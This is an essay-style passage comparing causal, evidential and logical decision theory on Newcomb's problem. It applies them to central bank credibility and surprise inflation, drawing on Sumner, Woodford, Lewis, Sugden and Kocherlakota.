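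Logical decision theory's support for restraint depends on how people forecast. In the inflation model, suppose that a share s of the public forecasts by following the government's actual reasoning, while everyone else expects the same inflation whatever the government decides. If the reasoning leads to restraint instead of expansion, average expected inflation is 4s points lower, which is worth 16s to the government. Expansion adds 8 to the government's payoff, so restraint is better only if more than half the public forecasts by following the government's reasoning.

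Arbital also argues that followers of causal decision theory work against themselves. Before the prediction, such a person would pay $10 for a guard who threatens to shoot two-boxers, and afterwards would pay another $10 to dismiss the guard. A follower of logical decision theory never needs the guard. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a chooser who foresaw dismissing the guard would realise that hiring one achieves nothing, and would sensibly pay only for a guard whom nobody could dismiss.

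Logical decision theory has unsolved problems of its own. Arbital acknowledges that its supporters have no general method for working out what else would change if a piece of reasoning had reached a different conclusion. An agent following the formulas they have written down would also give in to a sufficiently clever blackmailer. This is a problem for the bailout example, because a bank that takes reckless risks in the expectation of a rescue is doing something close to blackmail.

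In February 2016, the monetary economist Scott Sumner wrote on Econlib that he would take both boxes if the psychologist predicting his choice were right 99.999 per cent of the time, since the choice wouldn't affect the money. If the psychologist were right 100 per cent of the time, he would take one box, because the choice would then *cause* the earlier prediction. A reader objected that even at 99.999 per cent, one-boxing has an expected value of $999,990 and two-boxing only $1,010. Certainty would raise the first figure by $10 and lower the second by $10, so it is odd for the right answer to change at that point.

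Sumner's verdict makes more sense if 100 per cent means that the predictor *could not* be wrong, not merely that it never has been. Two of the four outcomes are then impossible, which removes the comparisons that the dominance argument relies on. No real public is an infallible predictor, and Sumner calls the markets that forecast Federal Reserve policy far from perfect. He does recommend one-boxing in monetary policy, but he relies on the argument from reputation, that the game repeats and credibility matters.

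### Central banks that refrain

Some economists have also held that a central bank can refrain from surprise inflation without a binding commitment. In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995), Bennett McCallum argued that economists should not presume that a bank without a means of commitment will have an inflationary bias. The bank can respond to booms and recessions and still keep average money growth low, because the average does not depend on the responses. He added that a contract between a government and its central bank only relocates the problem, since the two together still have a motive to break their word.

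McCallum's point that restraint is possible resembles the Newcomb argument for restraint but does not support it. A two-boxer can agree that restraint is possible and add that, once people have signed their contracts, it lowers the government's payoff by 8. The Newcomb argument depends on the further claim that good forecasts make this loss worth accepting.

Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, wrote in 1998 that central bankers can avoid the difficulty by aiming for the natural rate of unemployment rather than a lower one. Such a bank gains nothing from surprising the public, so its b in the model is zero and expansion no longer dominates. It resembles the delegate who has no use for the $1,000 more than a one-boxer.

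Michael Woodford's "timeless perspective" of 1999 comes closest to one-boxing. At each date, a bank that adopts it does what it would have wanted to commit itself to long before. *Timeless perspective vs. discretionary monetary policy in forward-looking models* compares this approach with discretion, which does harm in these models apart from the inflationary bias. Suppose that a rise in oil prices pushes up inflation. If firms expected tight money next year, they would raise prices less this year. But by next year the shock has passed, and a bank with discretion sees no reason to tighten. So even a bank like Blinder's, with no wish to surprise anyone, would like people to expect a policy that it will later prefer not to carry out.

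In every case compared, the timeless policy does at least as well on average as the best discretionary policy. A two-boxer can accept this, because it is the macroeconomic version of the observation that one-boxers end up richer. The average includes the benefit of favourable expectations, so it does not show what a bank should do once expectations are fixed. Woodford's approach is also a form of rule-based policy. It describes what a committed bank would do but does not explain why an uncommitted bank should do the same.

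### Right in equilibrium, or right whatever happens

The case for restraint assumes that people would have foreseen it. Newcomb's predictor is supposed to be reliable whichever option you take, but a public with rational expectations has to be right only about the policy that the government adopts in equilibrium. It may be right every time without being able to foresee a departure from that policy. Weber's predictor, for example, is right in equilibrium because it works out the chooser's best move. How people forecast determines whether they would foresee restraint, and what restraint would bring if they did not.

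Suppose the public solves the government's problem and signs contracts that allow for 4 per cent inflation. Restraint would then cause a recession, with a payoff of −16. The public may have a perfect record, but its probability of being right is 100 per cent given expansion and zero given restraint. The average of the two is only 50 per cent, so evidential decision theory also recommends expansion.

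Assuming a different kind of government doesn't help. If people were convinced that all governments think like one-boxers, they would expect zero inflation from every government, and a government that knew this could gain 8 by expanding. Forecasts of this kind favour restraint only if people follow the particular government's reasoning, including its mistakes and scruples.

People might instead judge the government by its character and record. Suppose they put the chance of restraint at 90 per cent if the record is good, and so expect inflation of 0.4 per cent, but put it at 10 per cent if the record is bad, and so expect 3.6 per cent. Restraint by a government with a bad record has a payoff of −14.4, nearly as bad as the full recession. Under either record, expansion has a payoff 8 higher than restraint. The government can look up its own record, so its choice gives it no further evidence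 of what people expected. Sumner would also take both boxes if the predictor based the prediction on genetics, and hope to be one of the exceptions.

If a cabinet does not know its own character, experienced observers may judge better than the ministers themselves how firm the cabinet will be when unemployment rises. By choosing restraint, the ministers would then get new evidence of what the observers had expected, and the two decision theories would disagree again. This could easily happen in a new government, at least until the ministers see the bond prices, which reflect the observers' expectations.

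People may also see the decision early, through a leak or the expression on a central banker's face. Either policy is then expected, so restraint has a payoff of 0 and expansion a payoff of −8. Causal decision theory recommends restraint here too, because the decision causes the expectation. This holds only if the government cannot change its mind. If it can reconsider after people have signed, they have seen only an intention, and an unexpected expansion is worth 8 as before. Sumner makes much the same point about a mind-reader. You would want to settle on one box beforehand, but if you had really settled on it, you would have no choice left to make when the boxes arrived.

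| How people forecast | Restraint | Expansion | Both theories recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| They solve the government's problem | −16 | −8 | Expansion |
| They go by a good record, which the government knows | −1.6 | 6.4 | Expansion |
| They go by a bad record, which the government knows | −14.4 | −6.4 | Expansion |
| They see a final decision before signing | 0 | −8 | Restraint |

Causal and evidential decision theory disagree only if the forecasts match the choice closely enough, the choice does not cause them, and the government cannot tell what they are. Monetary policy seldom meets all three conditions. The Federal Reserve watches asset prices, and Sumner points out that those prices already reflect the response investors expect from the Fed. When a crash shows that investors think this response will be too weak, the Fed has to do more than they expected. Newcomb's chooser cannot see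 what is in the box, and so cannot respond to the prediction in this way.

### A public with aims of its own

Workers, employers and lenders forecast because they want wages that keep up with prices and loans that repay their real value, which makes them look more like players in a game than like Nozick's Being. Robert Sugden raised a related difficulty in 1991. Decision theory in the tradition of the statistician Leonard Savage treats whatever the chooser does not control as a lottery with given odds, but another player's act depends on what that player expects the chooser to do. On this view, we cannot assume that the public is right nine times in ten and then calculate the best policy, because the public's accuracy is a result of the game.

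Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, had already argued that the predictor's motives are inessential. He identifies Newcomb's problem with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which you and a fellow prisoner may each take a visible $1,000, and each of you also receives $1 million if the other does not take theirs. Your choice must have no effect on whether you get the million, and the million must depend on some process that could serve as a prediction of your choice. The process can run before, during or after the choice, and nobody has to think of it as a prediction. Your fellow prisoner is such a process, as a rough replica of you in a replica of your situation. By this standard, a union that cares only about its members' pay can take the predictor's place in the government's problem as well as Nozick's Being could.

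Nor does the process have to be very accurate. Lewis averages two probabilities as the chooser estimates them, namely that the process is right if he takes the $1,000 and that it is right if he does not. The two ways of reasoning give different answers if the average is greater than

(1 + r)/2

where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. In the inflation model r is one half, and the formula gives the 75 per cent threshold.

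Lewis's argument answers the complaint about motives, but Sugden's objection is about the odds, which depend partly on the public's aims. People who forecast by solving the government's problem have an average accuracy of 50 per cent across the two policies, however good their record. Lewis was willing to call a case like this a version of Newcomb's problem, though one where the theories do not conflict. In that loose sense, Broome's claim to have found a practical Newcomb problem holds for almost any public that forms its expectations first. But the puzzle arises only if people would have been right often enough about *both* policies.

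Someone can accept the comparison without concluding that the government should show restraint. Lewis would take the $1,000 however reliable the predictive process was, so his followers can agree with Broome that the government faces a Newcomb problem and with Halperin that it should expand.

### What is left to decide

If people can deduce the government's policy, it is unclear what the government has left to decide or what an economist could usefully advise. Economists call this the determinacy paradox. O'Flaherty and Bhagwati (1993), in *Will Free Trade With Political Science Put Normative Economists Out of Work?*, illustrate it with a model by Guido Tabellini and Alberto Alesina. The current majority of voters borrows too much, because a later majority with different tastes may have to repay the debt. Before anyone knew their own tastes, everyone would have been better off with a balanced-budget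 rule. An economist could recommend that rule, but the model already explains what governments will do, so nobody is left to act on the advice.

Some economists hope to avoid this problem by advising the people who write constitutions instead of the governments that operate under them. Arguments for commitment often take this form, since they assume that someone is free to bind the government. O'Flaherty and Bhagwati reply that constitution-writers are no freer than anyone else. New Jersey's constitution, for example, has a passage on bingo games for senior citizens, which does not suggest a loftier process than ordinary legislation. They also reject the idea that a model with several equilibria leaves room for an adviser to pick the best. A model of a couple choosing between the ballet and a football game may have two equilibria, but the couple will go to only one event, and the model leaves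 out whatever determines which one.

O'Flaherty and Bhagwati base their own answer on everyday choices. A good enough social scientist could predict your breakfast, but you still have to choose it because you cannot consult the prediction first. They follow the philosopher Isaac Levi, who argued that nobody can predict his own decision before making it, because if he could, he would already have made it. Even if you could read a book of your whole life, you would have to decide whether to believe it, and they see this as the source of Newcomb's problem. They conclude that people should treat their own decisions as open, including decisions to give and seek advice. Advice makes sense when the adviser knows something that the listener doesn't and wants roughly the same result. They think advice to citizens often meets these conditions better than advice to governments.

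This explains why a predictable government should still deliberate, but not how it should do so. An adviser who favours expansion and one who favours restraint can both regard the government as free to choose.

A harsher view is that if others can predict your act better than chance, however hard you try to stop them, you are not free with respect to that act, and it makes no sense to ask what you should do. This sets the standard for freedom too high, since it implies that a cabinet has no choice if workers can reliably guess its policy six times in ten. It also wrongly treats the decision as dependent on the forecast. People who forecast a government's policy by following its reasoning are right only because the government reasons that way, and it still has to do the reasoning.

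*Practical Policy Evaluation* (Kocherlakota 2018) gives a less philosophical account of how a policymaker can still have a choice. Kocherlakota, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, models a policymaker making one decision in a long series, such as whether to raise interest rates by a quarter of a point. The public knows the policymaker's general strategy but not the policymaker's exact preferences on the day. Every possible decision is consistent with some set of preferences, so even a surprising one gives people no reason to revise their beliefs about the strategy. The policymaker can therefore consider unusual options, and advisers can help by estimating from past data how each option tends to turn out.

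The dispute over Newcomb's problem reappears in how they make those estimates. If the public in the inflation model has predicted each policy correctly nine times in ten, restraint has had better results on average, but expansion has had better results among years in which the public expected the same policy. Kocherlakota holds constant everything relevant that both sides knew at the start of the period, which would include the expectations already written into contracts. A policymaker who uses this method in the inflation model will therefore choose expansion, which corresponds to taking both boxes.
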